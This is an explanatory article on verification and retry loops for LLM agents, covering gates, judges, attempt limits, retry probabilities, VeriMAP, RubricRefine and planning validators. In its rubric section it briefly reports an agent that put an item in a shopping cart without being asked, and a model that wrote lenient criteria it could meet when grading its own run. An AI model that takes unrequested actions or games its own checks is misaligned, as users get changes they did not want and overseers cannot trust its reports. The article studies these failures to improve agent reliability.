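# Checking and retrying the steps of LLM agents, and what happens when the retries run out

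## The check-and-retry loop and the argument for it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, reads the result and chooses again. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that calls the tools, controls what the model reads next, counts attempts and ends the run. People now give agents jobs with many parts that depend on one another. One common way to keep a long job from going wrong is to check each part as the agent finishes it, let the agent retry if the check fails, and limit the number of tries.

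*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, uses a running example in which an agent must update a business report, its source workbook and its slides after new data arrive. A plan for this might have six steps. The agent imports the new figures, recalculates totals and growth rates, redraws the charts, rewrites the paragraphs that cite changed numbers, updates the slides, and emails the report to a manager. A step here is one unit of a plan whose result a program or a person can inspect before the next unit starts. A mistake in one step can carry over into later ones. If the agent compares March with the wrong month, the false growth rate goes into a chart, then a paragraph, then a slide, and the agent can carry out every later step correctly without exposing the error.

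A check is a test of a step's result, or of an action the model proposes, and the harness enforces its verdict, so the model's own approval is not enough to move on. A check written as ordinary program code is a gate. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that the regional figures in the workbook add up to the totals. It is harder to write code that tests whether a rewritten paragraph draws a fair conclusion from those figures, so the harness may use a language model for the verdict instead, and this kind of check is a judge. When a check fails, the next attempt receives an error log, which might contain an error trace, the rule that the result broke, or the judge's explanation.

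The harness also needs an attempt limit, K, which counts the first try: K = 3 means one try and two retries. Exhaustion is the state in which the check has rejected all K attempts at a step, and the fallback is whatever the harness does then. In outline:

```
for each step in the plan:
    log = empty
    repeat up to K times:
        result = the model attempts the step, given log
        verdict, error = check(result)
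        if verdict is "pass":
            keep result and go to the next step
        add error to log
    fallback(step, log)      # all K attempts failed
```

Designers agree on most of the loop but disagree about what should happen when the retries run out. In *VReAct* (2026), a design that pairs one check with each level of a task's specification, the system abstains, which means that it stops, reports that it has no answer, and names the level that failed. In the formal analysis in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the entire task likewise ends once the check has rejected every attempt at a step. *RegHarness* (2026), a study of robots that a model controls by writing code, includes a comparison system that does the opposite. It makes a "forced" commit, keeping the last result unverified. If that result is wrong and the harness does not flag it, the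 user receives a silent error, which is a wrong result with no sign that anything failed. A harness can also stop and ask a person.

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents HEART, a system that uses this loop. One model role plans a series of tool calls, another fills in their details, and a third, the Verifier, checks each result. It checks whether the result meets the step's objective, whether the details match the user's request, whether the tool ran without error, and whether it respected limits such as access permissions. If any check fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and revises the plan. After three revisions, another failure ends the run with a failure report.

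On ToolBench, a benchmark of requests to real-world software services, HEART's pass rate rose from 47.6% with no revisions to 75.1% with three. With five, it was only slightly higher, at 75.3%. The experiment did not test retrying without a diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from having more tries.

### Older versions of the loop

This structure long predates language models. Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University introduced the recovery block in 1975, as *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) recounts. Its aim was to let a system recover from design mistakes still present in its software, as well as from occasional hardware malfunctions, according to a reprint of the original paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978).

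*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes the recovery block, which consists of an acceptance test, a primary program, and one or more alternates that do the same job in a different way. The notation has the form *ensure* test *by* first program *else by* second program *else error*. If the primary program's result fails the test, the system restores the state it had before that program ran and runs the next alternate. If the last alternate fails, the block fails, and recovery moves up to the larger block that contains it.

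In Melliar-Smith's example, a program sorts a list of numbers. The acceptance test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. It does not check that the output contains the same numbers, because that would take more computation. A faulty program that returned 2, 2, 2 for the input 3, 1, 2 would therefore pass.

In a recovery block, each alternate is a separate program written in advance, whereas an agent's retry usually calls the same model again. A recovery block also hides every trace of the failure from the next alternate and keeps its log for engineers to study later, while the agent loop gives the log to the model.

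Melliar-Smith also acknowledged that the scheme assumed a correct specification, an acceptance test that recognised errors, a working mechanism for restoring the state, and alternates that failed independently of one another and of the test. He thought independence was the most doubtful assumption. He also found that when errors are already rare, using more than two alternates makes almost no difference to the rate of undetected errors, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the test misses. He concluded that recovery blocks alone would not meet the reliability requirements of flight control.

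Language-model versions of the loop became prominent in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt contained all the earlier drafts and criticisms. If the rounds ran out, the procedure returned the latest draft. With GPT-4, the share of programs the system sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but the score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the criticism, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded five percentage points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

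*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the loop among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the actor reads before its next trial. The memory usually holds one to three reflections. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, the evaluator could be a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or when it took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks, improving over 12 successive trials.

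In an experiment on factual questions, the system could retry each question until it had failed three times in a row. The pass-or-fail signal came from the correct answers, which a deployed agent would not have. Shinn and colleagues listed the lack of any formal guarantee of success as one of the method's disadvantages.

### The arithmetic of retries

Self-Refine and Reflexion repeat a whole answer or a whole task. The argument for checking after every step of a plan comes from a short calculation.

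Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step is right. If a plan has n steps, all of them must be right, and nothing checks them along the way, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a six-step purchasing job, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery, which succeeds 53% of the time at p = 0.9 and only 26% at p = 0.8. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a figure of about 60% for ten steps at p = 0.95. With 20 steps and p = 0.8, the probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

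Now add a perfect check, which passes every right result and rejects every wrong one, and let each attempt succeed or fail independently of the others. A step then fails only if all K attempts are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Its chance of ending right is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.8 and K = 3 this is 1 − 0.008, or 0.992, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.992²⁰, about 85%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, derive the same expression for Thea, a harness for robots, as the special case in which the evaluator never errs. Different attempt limits give the 20-step plan these chances:

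| Attempt limit K | Chance that a step ends right | Chance that the plan ends right | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 44% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 85% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.9984 | 97% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.99968 | 99.4% | 1.25 |

Retrying is appealing largely because it adds few attempts, as the last column shows. Most steps pass the first time, so K = 3 increases the number of attempts by only about a quarter. This figure leaves out the extra compute for the checks and longer prompts.

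The improvement depends heavily on where the retries go. Three tries at the entire plan, with a check only at the end, would raise the plan's success rate from 1.2% to just 3.4%, since each try has to get all 20 steps right. A retry budget shared across the whole plan falls in between. If the harness allows three retries in total, and each one repeats only the step that failed, the plan finishes about 30% of the time. HEART has such a shared budget, but it revises its plan after a failure, so the 30% is not a prediction about HEART.

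Retries slow the decline with length but do not stop it. At 100 steps, the same three attempts per step give a 45% chance of success. Ding and Wang argue that retrying and replanning draw on a finite budget, so they can soften the exponential decline but not remove it. The relative gain from the loop should still be largest on long plans, though *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* presents this as a hypothesis because its data do not test it cleanly.

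Part of the calculation holds even if the steps are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* shows that if every correct beginning of the plan leads to a correct next step with at least a given probability, multiplying these minimum probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole plan is correct.

The theorem treats repeated attempts at the same step as independent draws with a fixed chance of success, so a rejected attempt changes nothing about the next one. But a p of 0.8 could instead mean that the model always gets 16 of the 20 steps right and always gets the other four wrong, in which case no number of retries would finish the plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the same procedure unchanged may fail repeatedly. They still call the independence assumption conservative for a well-designed harness, arguing that diagnosing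 a failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

### Five premises

The calculation shows what the loop would achieve if five premises were true. Anyone who relies on the calculation for real work accepts all five, and experiments can test each one.

1. The check tells right from wrong. Let t be the chance that a right result passes and a the chance that a wrong one does; the perfect check has t = 1 and a = 0. A right result that fails is a false rejection and uses up an attempt. A wrong result that passes is a false acceptance, and the rest of the plan builds on it.

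2. A further attempt has a fair chance. Either the model's failures are partly a matter of luck, so that another draw may come out right, or the error log contains something that the model can use.

3. Steps that pass add up to a finished task. *RegHarness* points to the gap: a plan can pass at every step and still fail at the end, because the harness tests each step only against that step's own goal. A report whose totals, charts and slides are each in order may still leave out the comparison that the manager wanted.

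4. More attempts are affordable and harmless. Recalculating a growth rate three times costs a little money and time. Emailing the manager three times is different, and Xu and colleagues single out operations of this kind, where every repetition has an effect of its own. Before repeating one, they write, an agent that is unsure whether the earlier action took effect must look at the current state.

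5. Exhaustion is rare or safely handled. At K = 3 a single step exhausts its attempts only 0.8% of the time. Over 20 steps this becomes about 15%, and with a perfect check those runs are the only ones that fail. Roughly one run in seven would therefore reach the last line of the pseudocode, where the fallback decides what the user gets.

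## How a step is checked

People who build agents use "verification" to mean anything from a model rereading its own answer to a formal proof. *VReAct* sets four conditions for it. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the result. The harness must enforce that verdict. Each check must test one level of the specification, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where the fault lies. The number of rejections must be limited.

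An outside verdict and enforcement make something a check. Levels and limits are part of the loop around it, and a check can work without them. Even a good check proves much less than a formal proof, because it tests one result from one run and doesn't show whether the next will be correct.

Asking a model to review its own step without giving it new information is not a real check. Suppose an agent has recalculated the growth rates in a report, and the harness asks the same model whether the rates are right. The second call reads the same figures, so if the model picked the wrong month before, it may well accept the wrong month now. *VReAct* argues that such a reviewer can only agree, which adds no information, or object without any basis, which adds noise. Consistent with this, Madaan and colleagues found that the model in Self-Refine approved mathematics answers almost automatically. The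 review becomes more useful if the harness supplies something from outside, such as the source workbook or a calculator.

A confidence score works as a check only if the harness has a rule for acting on it. For example, if the rule is to reject any answer scored below 95%, the harness rejects a growth rate that the model is 90% sure of. A model that scores its own answer still has the same weakness as one that reviews its own answer.

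*VReAct* uses the word "guard" for a loop-control rule, which keeps the agent moving without testing whether a result is right. For example, if an agent repeats an action, a guard can return the stored result with a warning instead of running the action again. This can help an agent that is stuck repeating itself, but an agent can be wrong at every step without ever repeating an action. The pilot study in *VReAct* added guards and checks at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped.

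### Gates and judges

A gate takes almost no resources to run and always gives the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can be wrong. Melliar-Smith's sorting test, for instance, will pass the same wrong list on every run.

A judge can check things that are hard to express in code, but it requires at least one model call and may give different verdicts on the same result. It can also accept a mistake because it is well written, or reject a result for a reason that no attempt could satisfy. One judge in the *VReAct* pilot rejected every plan it checked because none guaranteed what a later search would return.

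Gates produced eight of the nine corrections in that small pilot. The ninth came from a judge, which flagged an answer as only a placeholder after seven gates had passed it. Writing a new gate for this mistake took three lines of code. *VReAct* therefore recommends running a judge during development, writing a gate for each mistake it keeps finding, and using judges in live use only for questions of meaning.

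In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tried to automate writing gates. They gave a language model GPT-4.1's outputs, labeled right or wrong, and asked for a few Python functions that would tell the right outputs from the wrong ones. The model then studied outputs that the functions had misjudged, diagnosed the problem and rewrote the functions. After 20 rounds, the program kept the set of functions with the best F1 score, which falls when the functions pass wrong outputs or fail right ones. Each final set had between one and six functions.

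On a benchmark of multi-step tool calls, functions written by GPT-5.4 improved from an F1 of 30.1 to 85.1, but these scores were measured on the same outputs that guided the search. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the functions to another model's outputs for the same tasks, the final set scored 49.7, the same as the first set. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions fell less, from 96.4 on the original outputs to 74.3 on the new ones.

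The Python functions also rely on a language model to extract the fields they read, such as the final answer, so a mistake in extraction can produce a wrong verdict. The best set of functions for competition mathematics compares the answer with a reference answer, which a deployed agent would not have. One function in the tool-call set fails any final reply that contains a phrase such as "please clarify". That may suit the benchmark, but an assistant with a real user should sometimes ask for clarification.

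Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave the functions to GPT-4.1 as tools for testing its drafts. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on a benchmark of detailed instructions, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on the tool calls. GPT-4.1 could ignore the test results, so the functions served as advice rather than checks in this setup.

### VeriMAP: tests written along with the plan

HEART, designed by Jin and colleagues, applies the same four criteria to every tool result. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, which writes new tests for each part of each task.

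VeriMAP's planner, which was GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, breaks the task into subtasks and records which ones need output from others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names for the inputs and outputs, and a set of tests. Some tests are short Python snippets that check the output's type, format or value. Others are plain-language criteria for a judge, such as that a news summary must mention the charges.

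A cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, then does the subtasks one at a time. It is given the instruction and inputs for its current subtask but not the original task. The harness runs the Python tests and sends each plain-language criterion to a judge, also GPT-4o mini, with access to the same tools. If any test fails, the subtask fails. On the next attempt, the model receives its previous output along with the Python error trace or the judge's explanation. It gets three attempts in all.

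If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the old plan, along with the inputs and outputs of the failed subtask and of the subtasks that fed into it. The planner then writes a new plan with new tests, and execution restarts from the beginning. VeriMAP can replan up to five times before it stops and returns a failure report.

If a subtask fails whenever any one of its tests fails, false acceptance is less likely, because a wrong result has to pass every test, but false rejection is more likely. For example, if a subtask has ten tests and each independently fails a right result 2% of the time, the tests together reject about 18% of right results.

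An algebra problem shows what a well-placed test can do. It asks whether some real number x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. Rearranging gives

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4).

The model proposed both x = 2 and x = −2 because the denominator is zero at each, but only x = 2 is right. At x = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every a. A generic judge, which was given only the result of the previous subtask, accepted the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had connected the final subtask to the equation from the first one and written a Python test that examined the symbols in the expression. The test failed, and the model corrected its answer on the next attempt. VeriMAP's test had the advantage of being code, but it also used the equation from the first subtask, which the judge was not given.

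Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a version that had no checks and a version with a generic judge, whose only criterion was the subtask's instruction. They also ran GPT-4.1 as a single agent with the same tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each system got right:

| System | MultiHopRAG (news questions) | HumanEval (short programs) | BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Olympiads (competition mathematics) |
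|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan, generic judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| Generic judge, no replanning | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
| VeriMAP, no replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

VeriMAP scored highest on every benchmark, but some of its leads over the single agent are small. It led by 0.4 points on Olympiads and by four points on BigCodeBench-Hard, or three tasks out of 74. Its lead over the version with a generic judge is usually wider, but better tests may not explain all of it, because that version was built on the one without checks, which passed raw text between subtasks, while VeriMAP used named fields in a fixed format.

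Replanning added more than nine points to VeriMAP's score on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. It added nothing to the generic judge's score on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because the judge passed every program and so never triggered replanning. The judge's false acceptance rate was 71.6%, and it never rejected a correct program. Xu and colleagues do not say what these are percentages of, but most of their error figures fit shares of all tasks. If these are too, the judge must have passed every program, since the system solved the other 28.4% of the tasks. With VeriMAP's tests, false acceptances fell to 23.0%, but false rejections rose to 21.6%. On Olympiads, the false acceptance rate was 55.4% with VeriMAP's tests and 65.4% with the generic judge.

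With other planners, VeriMAP sometimes scored lower than a single agent. Claude Sonnet 4 alone solved 95.7% of HumanEval and 84.4% of MultiHopRAG, but VeriMAP with Claude as its planner solved 87.6% and 64.6%. OpenAI's o3 also did better alone on HumanEval (95.5% against 89.0%), although VeriMAP raised its Olympiads score from 58.6% to 68.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a task, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it. The comparison is also uneven, because the single agent used the strong model throughout, while VeriMAP left most of the work to GPT-4o mini.

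Giving a judge specific criteria does not guarantee better verdicts. On MultiHopRAG, almost all of VeriMAP's tests were plain-language criteria, and the generic judge outperformed them with both o3 and Claude as planner. With Claude, even the plan without checks outperformed them and scored 74.2%.

VeriMAP cost roughly a tenth of a cent more per task than the single agent. Most of its spending went on carrying out subtasks, followed by checking and then planning. Its planner cost more than the one in the version with a generic judge because it also had to write the tests. On programming tasks, however, the checks cost much less because most of them ran as code. On easy problems such as GSM8K, VeriMAP's extra cost over the generic judge was larger, and the additional checking had less room to help.

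### How rubrics go wrong

A rubric is a set of plain-language criteria for a judge, and language models make characteristic mistakes when they write one. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe several they encountered at Microsoft while building the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that browse websites and fill in forms. This judge examines a whole run after it has ended, but the same mistakes would spoil a check on a single step.

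One mistake is the phantom criterion, a requirement that the user never stated. In one task, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent had supplied none of these, so it scored 5 out of 9 and failed. A revised rubric dropped those criteria, and the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. In a retry loop, the next attempt would also be told to add links that the user hadn't asked for.

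A rubric can also count one error several times. Another agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the rubric marks both steps wrong, the agent loses points twice for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues instead grade each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point.

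This way of grading helps a loop that retries single steps find the step that needs redoing, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth. The Universal Verifier therefore gives a process score for how well the agent carried out each part, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail the task.

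It also matters when the criteria are written. When a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same call, it tended to choose lenient criteria that the agent could meet, so Rosset and colleagues now have it write the rubric from the task alone. VeriMAP's planner initially has the same protection because it writes the tests before any attempt exists. It loses some of that protection on replanning, when it writes new tests after seeing what failed the old ones.

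Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the verifier had a kappa of 0.64. It passed 1% of the failed runs and rejected 32% of the successful ones. An older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark had a kappa of 0.31, passing 45% of failures and rejecting 24% of successes. With GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier used, the older judge passed fewer failures (10%) but rejected more successes (44%).

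On a second set of 106 runs, the verifier agreed with outside annotators' labels at a kappa of 0.58, about as well as two annotators agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). But this comparison favours the verifier, because the annotators settled on those labels after reading its verdict. Against the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier had rejected 62% of the successful runs. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. Some of the changes look justified. For example, one annotator had overlooked a cheaper Porsche in the search results. In other cases the annotators may have deferred to the verifier, and the study can't distinguish those changes from justified corrections.

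The Universal Verifier also needs a lot of computation. It made 65 model calls to judge a typical run with 47 screenshots, which would be far too many to repeat after every small step.

### Checking a program before it runs

Checking a step after it runs can't prevent a mistake such as booking the wrong hotel. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) moves the check before the action. Its agent writes a program that calls several tools, and the harness can run the program only once.

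First, a model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric, which then stays fixed. A judge reads the program without running it, marks each criterion pass or fail, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and suggests repairs. The agent revises the program for up to five rounds, stopping early if the score reaches 10 or stops improving. The harness then runs the version with the best score.

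The criteria cover the choice of tool, the names and number of arguments, the source of each value, and the form of the final output. Many such mistakes cause no error message. In one example, the program passes "-pool" to a booking tool to avoid hotels with a pool. The tool expects the names of features the customer wants, so the call would run normally but the result could be wrong. The judge rejects the call and suggests filtering out hotels with pools afterwards.

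This is why trial runs help less than one might expect. On M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that combine several tools, programs written in a single attempt succeeded 62% of the time, averaged over seven models. Free-form self-criticism raised the average only to 64% and lowered the scores of five of the seven models. Self-Debug, which runs the program and revises it based on the result, reached 74%. RubricRefine reached 86% without any trial runs. The same loop with one general rubric for every task reached 78%, so writing criteria for each task added eight points.

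In these experiments the same model wrote the program, the rubric and the verdict, which is in tension with the argument in *VReAct* about shared blind spots. When LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge programs written by GPT-4.1, the success rate barely changed, from 85.2% to 86.1%. They tested only one pairing, with three trials, so the result doesn't settle whether using a different model as judge helps. Comparing each call with the documentation, item by item, may leave less room for a shared blind spot than asking for a general opinion.

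LeVine and colleagues also built a gate for the same job, which parsed the program and compared every tool call with the documented names and arguments. On four OpenAI models, feedback from the gate raised success from 64–67% to 70–73%, while RubricRefine reached 85% or 86%. When the gate was used to pick the best of five programs, success fell to 54–57%, below that of a single attempt. The gate checked only the form of each call, so it could miss one that went to the wrong tool or contained an invented value. They acknowledge that a more capable program analyser might do better.

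The judge does better but takes more time and money. With GPT-4.1, RubricRefine took about 30 seconds and 14 cents per task, compared with 1.7 seconds and 0.4 cents for a single attempt.

RubricRefine also depends on correct documentation. In one experiment, LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with "arg0", "arg1" and so on, without changing the tools. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 71% to 60% with a single attempt. With RubricRefine, it fell from 83% to 42%, because the wrong names became criteria and the agent rewrote correct calls to match them. Missing information did less damage to RubricRefine's advantage. When the researchers cut three quarters of each tool's description, it succeeded 56% of the time, against 35% for a single attempt. They suggest comparing the documentation with the actual tools before writing a rubric, but have not tested this.

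A rubric can contain bad criteria even when the documentation is accurate. On API-Bank, where the agent must choose the next tool call in a conversation, RubricRefine scored about three points below a single attempt. It turned 62 correct calls into wrong ones. In 17 of these, the agent should have cancelled a registration. The conversation had earlier been about changing one, and the rubric led the agent to change it again.

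### The criterion nobody wrote

No rubric can list everything an agent should not do. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, but also put the sensor in a shopping cart. The rubric had no criterion for this because nothing in the task suggested it would happen. The Universal Verifier has a separate stage that checks for lasting changes the user did not request.

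A worked example in *VReAct* is harder to check, because no step contains an obviously unwanted action. The agent has to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. In the first subtask, the agent correctly finds that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second is to find the navigator father of a person whose name is associated with that region, and the agent wrongly returns Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third is to find who explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result. The agent answers James Cook, even though the previous result is a person, not a region.

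All three results pass because each is non-empty, has the expected type, comes from a tool call without errors, and appears in a paragraph that the agent retrieved. No gate compares one subtask's result with what the next subtask needs. *VReAct* proposes a gate that does, and it would stop the chain at the third subtask because a person has no east coast. If the second subtask had returned the wrong region instead, the new gate would have passed it too, because the types would have matched. Catching that error would require comparing the region with the original question.

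## What a passed check shows

All three results in the Cabot example passed their gates, although two were wrong. A check is sound if it never accepts a wrong result (a = 0) and complete if it never rejects a right one (t = 1). Either property is easy to get alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Whether a check is sound depends on what counts as wrong. The Cabot gates were sound for the properties they tested, such as a result's type, but not for whether the answer was correct. Likewise, a gate that adds up a workbook's regional figures can guarantee that they match the totals, but not that they come from the right month.

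If a check is sound for the property that matters, every result it accepts has that property, however unreliable the model is and however many attempts the model makes. A weak model needs more retries and leaves more steps unfinished.

### Plans that a program can validate

Automated planning is one of the few fields with a sound check that takes little compute. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The validator VAL checks each action's conditions in turn, updates the state after each action, and tests whether the final state meets the goal. If the plan fails, VAL can report what went wrong.

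Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in a loop with VAL. They used three kinds of problem. Blocksworld is about stacking three to five coloured blocks in a given order, and Logistics is about moving packages by truck and plane. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle as Blocksworld with misleading names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". From each kind they took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, and sent it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds:

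| Problems | Right on the first attempt | Failed problems then solved with VAL | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 26 of 600 | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

The share of problems solved fell from 82% to 10% when the names stopped making sense, but every plan that VAL accepted was valid in all three cases. The 45 unsolved Mystery problems ended with no accepted plan, which a harness can detect.

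A related experiment from the same year used GPT-4 itself as the judge. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how robots and other systems can use unreliable models, recounts the results. GPT-4 judged 100 Blocksworld plans and accepted 54 of the 55 valid ones, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Only 59% of the plans it accepted were therefore valid, barely more than the 55% of all the plans that were valid. With VAL in the loop instead, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

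Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a general proposal on results like these in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes plans and outside critics test them. Hard critics test correctness, while soft critics assess things like style and may be language models. The system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it. It is therefore as sound as its hard critics, but its completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a working plan.

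In a travel-planning test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, adding critics and up to ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate to about six times the baseline. The best earlier methods had succeeded 0.7% of the time, so the new rate would be only about 4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe the Blocksworld result as performance improving to 82%. This understates the result, because Valmeekam and colleagues retried only 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed. If those 50 were typical of its failures, the loop would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems.

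Later results weaken the first half of the proposal's title. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones in a single attempt, but only 24% of a harder set with up to 20 blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

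The argument about guarantees also applies to models that plan well. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every model's plan through VAL, because nothing in how a language model works ensures that its plans are valid. A better model raises p, which increases the yield and reduces the number of attempts, but only the check can rule out an invalid plan.

### Where a guarantee can come from

Samani and Atkeson generalise the point to any independently verified mechanism, meaning one that blocks a certain kind of error whatever the model produces. A validator such as VAL checks the output before anyone uses it. A filter changes dangerous commands during execution, for instance by limiting a robot's movement to places from which it can still avoid a collision. A runtime monitor switches control to a backup system when a problem is imminent.

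These guarantees have limits. A filter blocks only the violations that its model of the world can predict, and a monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. VAL checks a plan against a list of actions and conditions that someone wrote. If the list omits that a truck needs fuel, VAL will accept a plan that leaves the truck stranded. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers in NASA mission planning, who can at best issue "no objection" certificates, each from their own point of view.

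They also allow simulators and unit tests as hard critics, though Samani and Atkeson point out that passing a check in a simulator guarantees nothing about the physical outcome until someone has measured how far the simulator departs from reality. Unit tests run a program on only a few inputs and can miss errors on the rest.

Many requirements have no sound check. If a user tells a robot to fetch "the bowl" and there are two bowls, no program can look up which one the user meant. KnowNo, a system that Samani and Atkeson describe, uses example instructions with known answers to set a score threshold. The robot acts if only one option clears the threshold and otherwise asks for help. This limits how often the robot makes a mistake, provided that new instructions resemble the examples, but it can't rule out a mistake in any particular case.

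### The accuracy of accepted results

Without a sound check, the useful quantity is the chance that an accepted result is right. One attempt produces a right result that passes with probability pt, and a wrong result that passes with probability (1 − p)a. Adding these gives the chance of a pass, s = pt + (1 − p)a. The share of passing results that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)a).

Now let the loop retry, with attempts that are independent and equally difficult. It passes on attempt k with a right result if the check rejected the previous k − 1 attempts and a right result then passes, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × pt. Summing over K attempts gives

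(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴷ).

The first factor is the accuracy of what passes, and it does not contain K. The second is the yield, the chance that anything passes within K attempts. Retries therefore raise the yield without changing the accuracy of accepted results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that produces all its candidates at once and picks randomly among those that pass. The paper calls pt / s the precision ceiling because the system's success rate approaches but never exceeds it as the number of candidates grows.

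The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that a result is right are p to 1 − p. A pass multiplies them by t/a. With p = 0.8, t = 0.95 and a = 0.2, the odds start at 4 to 1, the pass multiplies them by 4.75, and they end at 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

That sounds good for one step, but a 20-step plan needs every step to be right. With K = 3, a step passes within its three attempts 99.2% of the time, so it is both accepted and right with probability 0.992 × 0.95, or about 0.942. The whole plan is accepted and right throughout with probability 0.942²⁰, about 30%. The table compares this with better checks, assuming that a mistake in one step doesn't change how often later steps pass:

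| Check, with p = 0.8 and K = 3 | t | a | Plans that finish | Plans right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Sound but not complete | 0.95 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| Complete but not sound | 1 | 0.2 | 92% | 35% |
| Neither | 0.95 | 0.2 | 85% | 30% |

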